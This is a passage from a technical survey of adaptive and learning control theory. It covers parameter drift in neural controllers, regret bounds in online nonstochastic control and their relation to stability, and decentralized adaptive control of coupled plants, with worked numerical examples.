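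**Deployment mismatch.** Galatolo and Lippi trained the compensator for 3,000 steps alongside a fixed controller, −0.80x, and then switched to a weaker one, −0.25x. In both phases, the update rule compared the next state with a target of 0.8x. The stronger controller overshot this target, so the compensator learned to undo part of that controller's action. This correction was harmful once the weaker controller took over. Small deviations grew by 26 per cent per step, and the state settled near 1.42 or −1.42 instead of zero. Perfect training would have increased the growth to 35 per cent per step.

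The change of gain alone caused the split. Raising the noise without changing the gain only widened the distribution. Resuming online learning brought the states back to a single cluster around zero, but the cubic weight was still 0.31 at the end of the run. Training with the deployment gain from the start avoided the split.

**Large learning rates.** With noise of 0.05, the weight on the constant function limits the learning rate, because each update multiplies that weight's error by one minus the rate. At a rate of 1.85, the error changed sign at every step but shrank to zero. Above 2.00, the equilibrium was unstable. Up to about 2.19, however, the weights only alternated between two values and the state stayed within about 0.08 of zero, so an engineer who watched only the state could have missed the unstable learning. Above 2.19, the weight on x became negative enough to make the plant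 unstable too, and the states spread over the whole available range.

The available range was −2 to 2 because the simulation folded any larger state back inside it. This removed, by assumption, the problem of the state leaving the compact set. With no fold, compensator or noise, the plant would push any state beyond 1.15 further outwards without limit.

The general theorem is also hard to use in advance. For this plant, Galatolo and Lippi prove that any positive weight penalty guarantees at least one equilibrium. With the features and noise of the main experiment, their explicit condition for a unique equilibrium in a given region would require a penalty above 10¹⁵⁰, compared with the 0.001 they used. They describe the condition as conservative and show that a small penalty preserves local stability when the network can represent the cubic term. An engineer with an unfamiliar plant would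 still have to compute J numerically, which requires a model of the plant.

### A model error that may grow with the signals

*Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* does not confine the state to a compact set. Its controller can use a neural network of fixed size whose weights, including those of the inner layers, lie in a known bounded set. At every step, it refits the network to the entire record of inputs and outputs. It then chooses the input for which the fitted model predicts the desired output. Apart from random noise, the real plant may differ from the best model by at most

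δ(1 + size of recent outputs + size of recent inputs).

The error may thus become arbitrarily large, provided it grows no faster than the signals. If δ is below a threshold, the average squared inputs and outputs stay bounded. This requires neither excitation nor convergence of the weights. In the long run, the average squared tracking error differs from the noise variance by at most a constant times

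δ^(4/(d+2)),

where d is the number of weights.

The exponent makes the result weak for large networks. Reducing δ by a factor of 100 reduces this error bound by a factor of 464 for a network with one weight, but only halves it for a network with 25 weights.

The tolerated model error depends on d in a similar way. One of the limits on δ has the form B^(−(d+2)/4), where B combines several constants of the model and the loop. If B = 10, for example, this limit is 0.18 for one weight and about 0.0000002 for 25. A wider or deeper network can also increase B, which lowers the limit further, and the paper leaves open whether the network's closer fit offsets the lower limit. Since the condition is sufficient but not necessary, a real controller may tolerate far more model error.

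A counterexample in the same paper shows that the bound on the weights is essential. The target output is zero, and the model class allows a narrow dip in the plant's response, centred at an unknown position θ. The true position is zero, and the output starts at 1. At each step, the estimator places the dip exactly at the current output, and the model still fits all past data perfectly. The controller then applies an input of twice the output to compensate for a dip that is not there, and the output doubles. The estimate of θ and the output both go to infinity, even without disturbances, noise or unmodeled dynamics.

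The theorem also has demanding assumptions. The computer must come within a fixed tolerance of the best possible fit at every step. Ordinary gradient training of a neural network does not guarantee this, so the result does not cover controllers that update their weights by gradient steps. The plant must not change, because old data count as much as new data. The linear growth limit excludes the unfolded cubic plant above, unless the designer already knows its cubic term. The paper contains no simulations.

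### Evidence for drift in neural controllers

The best physical evidence of drift comes from adaptive controllers without neural networks. In flight tests of Rohrs's counterexample on an unmanned aircraft, four adaptive gains drifted until the loop became unstable. A network with fixed inner layers, trained by the tracking-error rule, has the same equations, with φ(x) in place of the measured signals. Drift in that network is a close inference because the stability proof has the same gap and a few lines of algebra produce an example.

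Flights with neural controllers do not settle whether slow weight growth causes instability in practice. The main problem reported from NASA's F-15 flights was a tendency towards pilot-induced oscillation, not slow growth of the weights. Neural-Fly used leakage from the start, so its good results cannot show what would have happened without leakage.

In the simulations by Galatolo and Lippi, the weights settled at low learning rates even when the network could not represent the cubic term. These runs lacked much of what caused drift in the older examples. The update rule compared each new state with a one-step target, so there was no lag between the weights and the error. The noise averaged out over the 100,000 copies and supplied excitation. With the tracking-error rule in the tanh example, noise would instead make the weight rise faster, because it increases the average of x tanh x.

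There is less evidence for networks whose inner layers adapt. Galatolo and Lippi tested one network with eight hidden units and 25 weights for 1,500 steps, and its tracking loss fell smoothly to the level set by the noise. At 100 steps per second, that run would last 15 seconds and their longest run would last under seven minutes, but the drift in the tanh example takes eight hours. None of these studies reports a direct test, which would hold a real machine at a constant set point for days, with leakage and projection switched off and a backup controller ready, and record the weights of every layer.

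## What a regret bound says about stability

A Lyapunov argument shows that the state and weights of a loop stay bounded. Since 2019, a group of machine-learning theorists has judged learning controllers by their regret instead. They prove that a controller's total cost comes close to that of the best fixed controller chosen with hindsight, even if an adversary picks the disturbances. A regret bound limits the total cost, but it isn't necessarily a stronger guarantee than boundedness, because most of the proofs assume a stable loop before learning starts, and a low total cost can still include rare, large errors.

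### Control against an adversary

Agarwal, Bullins and colleagues (2019), in *Online Control with Adversarial Disturbances*, studied the plant

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + w(t),

where the controller knows the matrices A and B. The disturbance w can be any sequence within a size limit W, including the worst one for the controller. The cost can change at every step, and the controller sees it only after acting. Each cost must be convex, or bowl-shaped, in the state and input. Theorists call this problem online nonstochastic control.

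Regret here is the controller's total cost minus that of the best fixed linear feedback u = −Kx under the same disturbances and cost functions. The feedback's cost is calculated on the states it would itself have visited, so a learner that lets the state grow has higher regret.

The obvious method is gradient descent on K, but the cost isn't convex in K. Take a one-state plant that starts at zero, and let p be the factor by which the closed loop multiplies the state at each step. Then

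x(3) = p² w(0) + p w(1) + w(2).

Suppose the disturbances are 1, 0 and −0.25, and only the third state has a cost, x(3)². The cost is (p² − 0.25)², which has minima at p = 0.5 and p = −0.5 and a local maximum at p = 0. Gradient descent that starts at p = 0 stays there because the gradient is zero.

Agarwal and colleagues avoid this with a disturbance-action controller, which adds a learned function of recent disturbances to a fixed feedback:

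u(t) = −K x(t) + M₁ w(t−1) + … + M_H w(t−H).

If K cancels the plant's own motion in the example, x(3) = w(2) + M₁ w(1) + M₂ w(0) = M₂ − 0.25, and the cost now has a single minimum, at M₂ = 0.25. In general, the state and input are linear in the weights M, so a cost that is convex in the state and input is also convex in M. The change loses little, because setting M₁ = p, M₂ = p² and so on reproduces linear feedback with the factor p. A short memory is enough because these weights shrink. For p = 0.5, the twentieth is about one millionth.

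After each step, the controller calculates the disturbance as x(t+1) − A x(t) − B u(t). It then computes the loss it would have incurred by using the current weights throughout the last H steps, and takes one gradient step to reduce that loss. Finally, it projects the weights onto a bounded set, which has tighter limits on the weights for older disturbances.

### The stabilizing controller in the assumptions

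K never changes, and it must stabilize the plant from the start. Suppose it gives a closed-loop factor of 0.5, the disturbance is at most 1, and the limits on the weights add up to 1. The learned part of the input is then at most 1, so a state that starts at zero cannot exceed (1 + 1)/(1 − 0.5) = 4. This bound does not depend on what the controller learns, so even if a programming error reversed the sign of the gradient, performance would suffer but the state would stay within 4.

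The learned weights are harmless because they multiply disturbances and not the state. That is true only if the model is correct. Suppose the plant is x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + w(t), but the designer's model has 0.4x(t) in place of x(t). The calculated disturbance is then w(t) + 0.6x(t). With a fixed feedback of −0.5x and one learned weight, the loop becomes

x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + 0.6M₁ x(t−1) + w(t) + M₁ w(t−1).

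The loop is unstable for M₁ above 0.83, and at M₁ = 0.9 the state grows by 2.6 per cent per step. With a correct model, no value of M₁ could make the loop unstable. The model error makes the learned weight act as a feedback gain, so the designer has to choose the projection limit as carefully as in MRAC.

Hazan, Kakade and Singh (2020), in *The Nonstochastic Control Problem*, write that the disturbance can model deviations from linearity. But they assume it is bounded and fixed before the run, so it cannot depend on the inputs. This excludes unmodeled lags such as Rohrs's fast poles.

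### How fast regret grows

| What the designer knows | Disturbances | Costs | Growth of regret over T steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant and a stabilizing K | adversarial | convex | √T log T |
| Plant and a stabilizing K | random | strongly convex | (log T)⁷ |
| Only a stabilizing K | adversarial | convex | T^(2/3) |
| Neither | adversarial | convex | start-up cost + T^(2/3) |
| Neither | adversarial | strongly convex | start-up cost + √T |

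In *Logarithmic Regret for Online Control* (2019), Agarwal, Hazan and Singh obtained the (log T)⁷ rate for random noise and strongly convex costs, which curve upwards at least as much as some parabola. *Logarithmic Regret for Adversarial Online Control* (2020) presents the first efficient algorithm with logarithmic regret for arbitrary adversarial disturbances. These rates describe very long runs. Ignoring constants, (log T)⁷ falls below √T only after about 10²⁴ steps.

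When the plant is unknown, Hazan and colleagues first add a random input of +1 or −1 to the stabilizing feedback for T₀ steps. Least squares can give wrong estimates under adversarial disturbances, so they instead correlate each random input with the states that follow it. A disturbance fixed in advance can match those random signs only by chance. As before, they balance the regret from exploration against the regret from the remaining model error, which makes T₀ about T^(2/3) and gives the rate in the table.

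The last two rows come from *Black-Box Control for Linear Dynamical Systems* (Chen and Hazan, 2020). Its controller starts without a stabilizing K. It identifies the plant with large inputs, computes a stabilizing K from the estimates, lets the state decay, and then starts to minimize regret. The control cost of this start-up phase does not depend on T, but it is exponential in the size of the plant.

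Some later bounds depend on the observed costs. Mhaisen and Iosifidis (2023), in *Adaptive Online Non-stochastic Control*, replace √T with the square root of a sum that grows with the gradients of those costs, so the bound is tighter when the gradients are small. They assume for simplicity that the plant is stable without feedback, and note that a known stabilizing K would also work.

### When low regret implies stability

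*Implications of Regret on Stability of Linear Dynamical Systems* (Karapetyan, Tsiamis and colleagues, 2022) shows that, for one class of controllers, even a weak regret bound establishes stability. The bound only has to be linear, meaning that regret over T steps never exceeds C₀ + C₁T, for every allowed disturbance and every initial state within a given range. This is weak because a controller with linear regret can do worse than the best inputs in hindsight by a fixed amount at every step.

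Suppose a fixed gain gives the closed loop x(t+1) = f x(t) + w(t), with a cost of at least x² per step. If f = 1, a constant disturbance W drives the state to tW, and the total cost is about W²T³/3, which eventually exceeds any linear bound. If |f| is below 1, the state stays bounded and the cost grows at most linearly. So a fixed gain's regret grows at most linearly exactly when the loop is stable.

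Karapetyan and colleagues extend one direction of this to gains that change over time by showing that linear regret implies that the state goes to zero when there is no disturbance. The converse is false. For example, if the loop multiplies the state by t/(t+1) at step t, the state decays as 1/t without a disturbance but grows to about t/2 under a constant disturbance of 1.

The theorem applies only when the gains do not depend on past states or inputs. The proof uses a disturbance that the loop amplifies, and relies on the gains staying the same when that disturbance is applied. In an adaptive loop, a different disturbance produces different gains, so the theorem does not cover the learning controllers in the table. Karapetyan and colleagues leave adaptive policies to later work.

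The cost must also reveal the state, meaning that it must be at least some fixed multiple of x². Their counterexample is a discounted cost, which gives later steps less weight. As an illustration, take

x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t),

with a cost of x² + 10u² that counts half as much at each further step. The best controller for this objective is u = −0.144x, which leaves the state growing by 5.6 per cent per step. From a start at 1, the state reaches about 230 after 100 steps, yet the total discounted cost is only 2.7. Without disturbances, this unstable controller has no regret at all. Karapetyan and colleagues prove that such a controller can keep linear regret under bounded disturbances too.

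This matters for reinforcement learning, where discounting is common. A cap on the cost can also hide instability. If each step costs between 0 and 1, every controller has a regret of at most T over T steps, whether or not it is stable.

### The choice of comparison policy

The policies used for comparison must include one that stabilizes the plant. For the plant x(t+1) = 1.1x(t) + u(t), every feedback gain between 0 and 0.05 leaves the loop unstable, so a learner could match the best of these gains and still diverge.

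A comparison policy can stabilize the system and still perform poorly. *Revisiting Regret Benchmarks in Online Non-Stochastic Control* (Hebbar and Langbort, 2025) considers costs that are lowest away from zero. If the cost is (x − 5)² and there is no disturbance, every stabilizing linear feedback drives the state to zero, where the cost is 25 per step. A constant input that holds the state at 5 would eventually reduce the cost to zero. A learner with no regret against linear feedback might therefore still incur a cost of 25 per step.

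Hebbar and Langbort compare their learner with the best constant input instead. The learner keeps a target state, applies the input that would hold the plant there, and moves the target by gradient descent on the observed cost. Its regret grows as √T, and in their simulations the total cost was lower than with the method of Agarwal and colleagues. They assume bounded inputs and a plant that is stable or has been stabilized by a known feedback, so the state is again bounded before learning starts.

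For a fixed quadratic cost, this learner is an integral controller. Suppose the plant follows its target z as x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + 0.1z(t), and the cost is half the squared distance of x from a set point. The learner then moves the target in proportion to the tracking error, and the loop is stable only if the learning rate is below 1. The theorem uses a rate proportional to 1/√T, which is far smaller than 1 for a long run. Raising the rate to speed up learning would reduce the delay margin, as with any integral controller.

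### Rare excursions and repeated mistakes

A regret bound limits an adaptive controller's total cost but not its largest error. Suppose the cost is x² and the controller runs for T = 10⁸ steps, which takes more than eleven days at 100 steps per second. A regret bound of √T is then 10⁴, the cost of a single step at |x| = 100. The bound therefore allows one such excursion if the controller otherwise matches the comparison policy, and the excursion adds only 0.0001 to the average cost. A bound of T^(2/3) allows an excursion to |x| = 464.

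The regret bound also doesn't necessarily limit the state in the long run. Suppose the state reaches 10 at step 10⁴, 100 at step 10⁸, 1,000 at step 10¹², and so on. The extra cost never exceeds 1.02√T, but the excursions grow without limit. This can't happen with a disturbance-action controller on a correctly modeled plant, because K and the projection keep the state bounded. For a learner without these safeguards, the regret bound doesn't rule out such growth.

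Sublinear regret, which grows more slowly than T, rules out some of the old failures. In Åström's example, bursts recur every few hundred steps, which would raise the average cost permanently. A learner with sublinear regret can keep bursting only if the bursts become rarer or smaller.

A low measured regret is much weaker evidence of stability than a proven bound. In the one-gain loop with two hidden lags, the cost would have fallen for nearly all of the 45 minutes before the loop failed.

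The same gap appears when an engineer counts a controller's mistakes, meaning the steps at which it violates a requirement such as staying within a safe range. Ho, Le and colleagues (2021), in *Online Robust Control of Nonlinear Systems with Large Uncertainty*, point out that the average number of mistakes per step can go to zero while the total grows without limit. For example, a controller that makes a mistake at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on never stops making them, but it makes only 10,000 in the first 10⁸ steps.

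Ho and colleagues therefore designed a controller with a finite limit on the total. It keeps the set of models that fit all the data so far and selects one of them. A robust controller, designed to tolerate small errors in the selected model, then chooses the input. The selection changes only when new data require it, and by as little as possible.

A simple case shows why the number of mistakes is finite. Suppose one unknown parameter lies in an interval of length 4, and the selected value always moves to the nearest point that still fits the data. New data can only shrink the interval, so the value never reverses direction and moves by at most 4 in total. If every mistake forces a move of at least 0.5, there can be at most eight mistakes.

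The method also limits how large the state can get. In 900 simulated cases of swinging up a pole on a cart, it performed only slightly worse than a controller that knew the true model. Its guarantee assumes that the initial set contains the true plant, including a bound on the disturbance. This assumption is a much broader form of the old one that the designer knows the plant's order.

### Model error that grows with the state

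In *Robust Online Control with Model Misspecification*, Chen, Ghai, Hazan and Megretski allow a model error that grows with the state. Their plant is

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + w(t) + f(t),

where f is an outside disturbance and w is the model error, which can depend on all past states in any way. Up to any time, the size of w may be at most h times the size of x, where the size of a signal is the square root of its summed squares. The number h measures how much model error the controller tolerates.

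The l2-gain measures performance as the largest possible ratio of the size of x to the size of f. The small-gain theorem implies that a loop with an l2-gain of g tolerates any model error h below 1/g. But for an unknown plant with d states, the l2-gain must grow exponentially with d in the worst case. If it were 2^d, the loop for a plant with 20 states would tolerate a model error of about one millionth.

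Their algorithm does much better for fully actuated plants, which have an independent input for every state. It tolerates

h = 1/(12√d),

which is 0.083 for one state and 0.019 for 20. This limit does not depend on how large A might be.

The algorithm begins with an assumed size q for the disturbance and applies one large input in each direction. The next state is then almost equal to Bu, which reveals B one column at a time. The algorithm then pushes the state far along each axis and applies no input for one step, so the following state reveals a column of A. Larger probes reduce the effect of f but not of w, which grows with the state, so every column keeps an error of order h. With d columns, the total error can reach about h√d, which is why the limit contains √d.

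The controller uses these estimates to compute a gain that makes the loop contract, and then keeps that gain fixed. It explores again only if the total size of the state shows that q was too small. Its gain therefore can't drift while the loop behaves normally, unlike the gains in Rohrs's simulations.

The proof relies on very large probes. For a plant with one state, where A and B are at most 2 in size and B is at least 1, the proof's constants make the first probe 600 times q, and the next probe pushes the state to about 23 million times q. These constants are too large for a real machine, so a practical version would use smaller ones.

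A finite l2-gain also allows large peaks in the state. A disturbance that stays at 1 for 10⁸ steps has an l2 norm of 10⁴, so an l2-gain of 2 would allow the state to reach 20,000 at a single step.

An example in the paper shows why full actuation matters. A plant has two states and one input. Each state doubles at every step, and the input reaches the first state only through a weak coupling of strength ε. A model error of size ε can cancel that coupling, and the first state then keeps doubling whatever the controller does. No algorithm can therefore guarantee stability for this plant when h is as large as ε.

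The theorem also does not cover Rohrs's plant, because the plant has three states and one input. The paper leaves open plants with fewer inputs than states, as well as model errors in the inputs. Most actuator lags fall into these open cases, including the two hidden lags in the one-gain loop.

### Why the start-up cost is exponential

Chen and Hazan proved the lower bound behind these results. For any controller that starts without a stabilizing feedback, there is a plant on which its regret is at least exponential in a number L. L combines the plant's dimensions with bounds on the plant's size, the difficulty of controlling it and the steepness of the costs. The lower bound holds even for randomized controllers and without any disturbance.

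The state grows while the controller is still learning. Suppose A doubles the length of every vector and turns it in an unknown direction. From a state of length 1, the controller has no way to determine which input would cancel the next movement, so on some plants the state at least doubles. This step provides data about A in only one direction. The new state can point in a direction the controller has no data about, and the state doubles again. On the worst plants this continues for a number of steps proportional to the number of state variables. Ten doublings bring the state's length to 1,024 and the quadratic cost of that step to about a million.

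A single small disturbance can start the whole sequence, so the l2-gain must also be exponential. This start-up loss occurs only once, so it is compatible with a polynomial factor on √T, such as StabL's, when T is large enough. If the loss were 2⁴⁰, √T would not reach it until about 10²⁴ steps.

Uncertainty is expensive even with a single state. Let

x(t+1) = a x(t) + u(t) + f(t),

where the designer knows only that a lies between −M and M. *Robust Online Control with Model Misspecification* includes a proof that any controller with a finite l2-gain over the whole range has a gain of at least M/8 at every value of a. With M = 80, the gain is at least 10 even if a happens to be zero, when applying no input at all would give a gain of 1. A controller that must be ready for the hardest plant in the range thus performs worse on the easiest one too.

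### Plants that no controller can learn to stabilize

In all these linear examples, some controller eventually stabilizes the plant. Liu (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Adaptive Stabilization with an Unknown Growth Exponent*, examines when this is impossible. For positive y, the plant is

y(t+1) = a y(t)^b + u(t) + w(t+1),

and for negative y the power term changes sign. The disturbance is bounded. If the controller knows b but not a, earlier work had shown that it can keep the state bounded when b is below 4 but not when b is 4 or more.

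A rough calculation explains the number. Let the disturbance be at most 1. After the plant has moved from y(t−1) to y(t), the controller knows a to within about 1/|y(t−1)|^b. Its prediction of the power term at y(t) can therefore be wrong by about |y(t)/y(t−1)|^b, and this error becomes the next state. With s = log|y|,

s(t+1) = b[s(t) − s(t−1)].

If s grows by a factor z at every step, then b = z²/(z − 1), which is at least 4 for z above 1. At b = 4, s can double at every step, which squares the state each time. For smaller b, s oscillates instead, and the state soon returns to about the size of the disturbance.

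If b is also unknown, the controller needs observations at two different sizes of y, and the older, less accurate one limits the prediction. The equation becomes s(t+1) = b[s(t) − s(t−2)], and steady growth requires b = z³/(z² − 1). The smallest value of this expression is 3√3/2, or about 2.6. Liu proves that this is the exact limit when the exponent can take any value in an interval, however short.

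The form of the uncertainty matters more than its amount. Some controller can stabilize every plant with a in a given bounded range if the designer knows that b is either 2.9 or 3.1, but no controller can if b may be anything between 2.9 and 3.1. In that case, every controller has some plant in the range, starting state and bounded disturbance for which the logarithm of the state grows exponentially. A controller designed with the true a and b would keep the state no larger than the disturbance, so a learner's regret against it would have no useful bound.

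## Several adaptive controllers on coupled plants

The guarantees so far cover one controller on one plant. Power grids, heating networks and groups of aircraft consist of many plants that affect one another, and connecting them all to one central controller is often impractical. In decentralized adaptive control, each plant has its own adaptive controller, which uses only local measurements. *Decentralized Control and Decentralized Adaptive Control* (Narendra, 2006) calls the arrangement strictly decentralized when the controllers exchange no signals while they run. Each controller then becomes part of the system that its neighbours must control.

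### Why a neighbour is not an ordinary disturbance

Take the one-gain loop again, where k rises at a rate of x² and two lags of 0.1 seconds make the loop unstable above k = 20. Now let a neighbouring plant with state x₂ push on it:

dx₁/dt = u₁ + c x₂ + d₁.

Controller 1 doesn't measure x₂, so c x₂ looks like part of the disturbance. The usual repairs are designed for disturbances whose size doesn't depend on what the controller does. But if the second plant also receives a push of c x₁, its state settles at c x₁/k₂, and the first plant receives a push of c²x₁/k₂ in return. With c = 3, this returning push is 1.5x₁ when k₂ = 6 and 4.5x₁ when k₂ = 2.

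A designer therefore cannot bound the neighbour's signal without first showing that x₁ is bounded, which is what the stability proof was meant to establish. With this feedback through the neighbour, the first plant behaves like an unstable plant whose growth rate changes as controller 2 adapts.

According to Narendra, most researchers before 2002 treated the outputs of neighbouring plants as disturbances and looked for conditions under which all signals would stay bounded. When he simulated two coupled plants with controllers designed this way, the outputs never converged to their targets, and in some cases the whole system became unstable.

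### Weak coupling and leakage

*Decentralized adaptive control of interconnected systems* (Ioannou, 1986) showed that a decentralized adaptive scheme can become unstable no matter how weak the coupling is. This is surprising because a fixed controller with a reasonable stability margin tolerates any sufficiently weak coupling.

Parameter drift is one way this can happen. Suppose the neighbour's controller works perfectly and holds x₂ at a set point of 1. With c = 0.1, the one-gain loop then receives a constant disturbance of 0.1. By the inverse-square rule, the loop fails after about 270,000 seconds, or three days. Weakening the coupling to c = 0.01 delays the failure to about ten months but does not prevent it.

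The first remedy was to add leakage to each local update rule. *Decentralized indirect adaptive control* (Praly and Trulsson, 1986) summarizes a 1985 result by Ioannou and Kokotovic for this method. The result gives sufficient conditions under which signals that start inside a region of attraction converge to a set around the desired behaviour. The size of this set depends on the reference signals. The dominant part of each isolated plant had to have relative degree one.

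Ioannou covered relative degrees of one and two, and allowed for nonlinear effects and bounded disturbances. His conditions guarantee that state and parameter errors converge exponentially to a bounded set, so coupled controllers can get close to their targets and stay there, but may not reach them. Without coupling or disturbances, the tracking errors go to zero.

Praly and Trulsson studied the discrete-time case, with the projection and normalization that Praly had used for a single plant. Each local controller estimates a model of its own plant as if the others did not exist. Everything the model omits, including the coupling, has to satisfy

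(omitted effect)² ≤ ε × (sum of the squared signal sizes of all the plants),

apart from a bounded disturbance. Signal size here includes a fading memory of past inputs and outputs. Their theorem states that all signals stay bounded if ε is below some threshold. So the coupling may grow with the neighbours' signals, as long as it is a small enough fraction of them.

The theorem also requires that the projection set contain the correct local parameters and that a stabilizing controller can be computed for every model the estimator produces. Praly and Trulsson assumed the second condition to keep the paper simple. They also pointed out a problem with normalization. The update rule is designed to reduce the prediction error divided by the signal size, but that ratio can also become small because the signals grow without limit. A proof therefore has to show separately that the signals are bounded.

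Their error bound also holds only intermittently. Each local error is guaranteed to be small at least once in every stretch of K steps, but may oscillate in between. Faster adaptation raises the bound, and greater uncertainty about the initial model increases K.

Local normalization has a weakness in coupled systems. When the neighbour's signals are large and the local ones are small, the coupling produces a large error but the normalizing denominator stays small. *Decentralized indirect adaptive control of interconnected systems* (1991) therefore includes the outputs of all the plants in each normalizing signal. The controllers then have to exchange those outputs, so the scheme is no longer fully decentralized. *Discrete-time decentralized adaptive control* (1988) allows the exchanged signals to arrive late. Global stability holds for any finite delay, but the bound on the remaining tracking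 error grows with the delay.

### Raising the gains until they outweigh the coupling

Donald Gavel and Dragoslav Šiljak instead restricted where the coupling may act, without limiting its strength. They developed this approach from 1984 onwards and published it in fuller form in 1989. *High gain adaptive control of decentralized systems* requires the coupling to enter each plant at the same point as the control input. According to Praly and Trulsson, the 1985 version also requires the coupling to be accessible to the measured outputs.

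The condition on the input means that a controller can oppose the neighbour's push directly. The one-gain example satisfies it, and without the lags the proof is short. For two plants with coupling c in both directions and no disturbance, take

V = ½[x₁² + x₂² + (k₁ − K)² + (k₂ − K)²].

The update rule dk/dt = x² cancels the terms in k₁ and k₂, which leaves

dV/dt = −K(x₁² + x₂²) + 2c x₁x₂ ≤ −(K − c)(x₁² + x₂²).

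This is never positive if K is at least c. K appears only in the proof, so nobody has to choose it or know c. Each gain rises until the state stops moving. *High gain adaptive control of decentralized systems. Revision 1* therefore treats the strength of the coupling as unknown and lets the gains adjust to a level that stabilizes the whole system.

If the coupling enters elsewhere, high gain may be useless. Suppose each plant has an internal state z that its input does not affect, with

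dz₁/dt = −z₁ + 2z₂ and dz₂/dt = −z₂ + 2z₁.

Each z decays when its plant is isolated. But when the plants are coupled and z₁ and z₂ are equal, both grow in proportion to e^t, whatever gain the controllers apply to x.

When the controllers measure all the states, the method can make the remaining tracking error as small as desired, but only with high feedback gains. *Decentralized adaptive control of large scale systems, with application to robotics* also uses high local gain to make each plant stable enough to overcome the disturbances from its neighbours. Rohrs's objection is stronger here because the coupling requires a minimum gain, while unmodeled lags still limit how high the gain can be.

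### Two coupled loops with hidden lags

The following calculation puts numbers on this conflict. Couple two copies of the one-gain loop with strength 3:

dx₁/dt = u₁ + 3x₂ + d₁ and dx₂/dt = u₂ + 3x₁ + d₂.

Each control signal, −k₁x₁ or −k₂x₂, still passes through two lags of 0.1 seconds. If the gains are equal, the average of the two states and half their difference move independently of each other. The coupling adds 3 times the average to the average's rate of change, and subtracts 3 times the difference from the difference's. With k frozen, the average has the characteristic polynomial

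(s − 3)(s + 10)² + 100k = s³ + 17s² + 40s + 100k − 300.

The Routh criterion requires the constant term to be positive, so k must exceed 3. It also requires 17 × 40 to exceed 100k − 300, so k must be below 9.8. The same calculation for the difference gives an upper limit of 33.8, so the average sets the upper limit. With the coupling, a loop that was stable for gains between 0 and 20 needs a gain between 3 and 9.8. At the upper limit, the plants oscillate together at 6.3 radians per second.

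Now let both disturbances equal 1. The average settles at 1/(k − 3), compared with 1/k for a single loop. This larger error drives each update rule further than before:

- With leakage of 0.001k, the gain would balance where 1/(k − 3)² = 0.001k, at k = 12.1.
- A dead zone of 0.1 stops adaptation only when 1/(k − 3) has fallen to 0.1, at k = 13.
- Projection with a limit of 15 allows both of these values and stops neither.

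All three settings were safe for a single loop under the same disturbance, but the gain now exceeds 9.8 with each of them. The failure also comes much sooner than in a single loop, which took 45 minutes to fail. Starting from settled loops with k = 5, the gain reaches 9.8 in about 100 seconds under the original update rule, and leakage delays this only to about 140 seconds.

Unequal starting gains do not help. The plant with the lower gain has the larger state, so its gain rises faster until the two gains are nearly equal.

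A test could easily miss the problem. If an engineer locks the second plant at zero and tests the first, the upper limit is still 20. If both controllers are running but the disturbances have opposite signs, each plant's response partly cancels the disturbance on the other, and the states settle at ±1/(k + 3). The gain then stops at 8.1 with leakage and at 7 with the dead zone, both inside the stable range. The same controllers fail when the disturbances have the same sign, as they would if one gust or one change in supply voltage reached both plants.

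The range also depends on how strong the coupling is. For strength c, equal gains must lie between

c and c + (20 − c)(5 − c)/5.

The range of equal gains that work is 1 to 16.2 at c = 1 and 4 to 7.2 at c = 4. By Gavel and Šiljak's argument, raising the gains would be enough, but with these lags no equal pair works at c = 5.

Adding plants has the same effect as strengthening the coupling. If every plant acts on every other with strength 1, two plants behave like the case c = 1, three like c = 2 and six like c = 5. Connecting a sixth plant to five stable ones would make the whole group unstable at every common gain, even if the existing controllers were unchanged.

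### Retuning the repairs

The retuned settings in the table aim for a gain near 6, comfortably inside the range.

| Repair | Setting that was safe alone | Gain it allows once coupled | Retuned setting | Gain after retuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage | 0.001k | 12.1 | 0.2(k − 6) | 6.4 |
| Dead zone | adapt if \|x\| > 0.1 | 13 | adapt if \|x\| > 0.33 | 6 |
| Projection | k < 15 | 15 | k < 6 | 6 |

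The retuned leakage pulls the gain towards 6 instead of zero. Ordinary leakage at a rate of 0.0185 also gives k = 6 while the disturbance lasts, but when the disturbance ends, the gain leaks down towards 3, where the coupling starts to outweigh the feedback. The loops could in principle come to rest at k = 3 with a small error, but the lags make deviations from that point grow. A single loop would have stayed at zero, but the coupling makes two otherwise harmless plants unstable together.

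The retuned dead zone allows an error of 0.33 in both plants, instead of 0.1. A narrower zone can't restore the old accuracy, because even at k = 9.8 the error would be 0.15. The retuned zone also fails to limit the gain under a common disturbance of sin 6.3t. The disturbance produces an oscillation of amplitude 1.4/(9.8 − k), which is 0.37 at k = 6. This is outside the dead zone, so the gain starts rising and eventually passes 9.8. Under the same disturbance, the retuned leakage holds the gain at about 6.4, and projection holds it at 6.

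Projection is again the most reliable fix, because the loops are linear and stable once both gains reach the limit. But the limit of 6 depends on several facts that a local designer may not know.

**The size and sign of the coupling.** The lower limit of 3 comes entirely from the coupling. If the push on one plant had the opposite sign, equal gains anywhere between 0 and 14 would work. A designer who has only an estimate of the coupling's size therefore has to plan for the worse sign.

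For constant signals, stability requires the product of the two controllers' gains, k₁k₂, to exceed 9. If one designer limits k₁ to 6 and the other limits k₂ to 1.4, the product can reach only 8.4 and the states grow, although either loop would be stable alone.

The designers also need to know the lags in both loops, since these set the upper limit. To set the dead zone, they need a bound on both disturbances. If a disturbance of 1 acts only on the second plant and both gains are 6, the first plant still has an error of 0.11.

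One designer can sometimes keep both plants stable. If the first designer limits k₁ to 6 and the second keeps the old limit of 15, the pair is stable at those gains by the Routh criterion, with errors of 0.22 and 0.11. The loops then tend to oscillate at different frequencies, so neither reinforces the other as strongly. But the first designer would have chosen 6 only after learning about the coupling.

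### Sharing reference signals

Controllers can exchange some of this knowledge before they start. Narendra and Oleng (2002), in *Exact output tracking in decentralized adaptive control systems*, proved that strictly decentralized controllers can bring all tracking errors to zero if they share their prior information. Mirkin (2003), in *Comments on "Exact output tracking in decentralized adaptive control"*, pointed out that he had already obtained the result. Narendra later credited him with discovering it independently and earlier.

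The method splits each neighbour's state x_j into the value that its reference model prescribes, x_mj, and the error e_j. A coupling term with an unknown coefficient l then becomes

l x_j = l x_mj + l e_j.

Each controller has a copy of its neighbour's reference model and command, so it can compute x_mj without communication. It can then estimate l the same way it adapts its other gains, and cancel l x_mj. This leaves l e_j, which disappears if the neighbour tracks well. To keep the two errors from amplifying each other in the meantime, each controller adds a fixed feedback −γe on its own error.

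Narendra proves that this works for N linear plants if

γ > ½(N − 1) × (largest value of l²/q),

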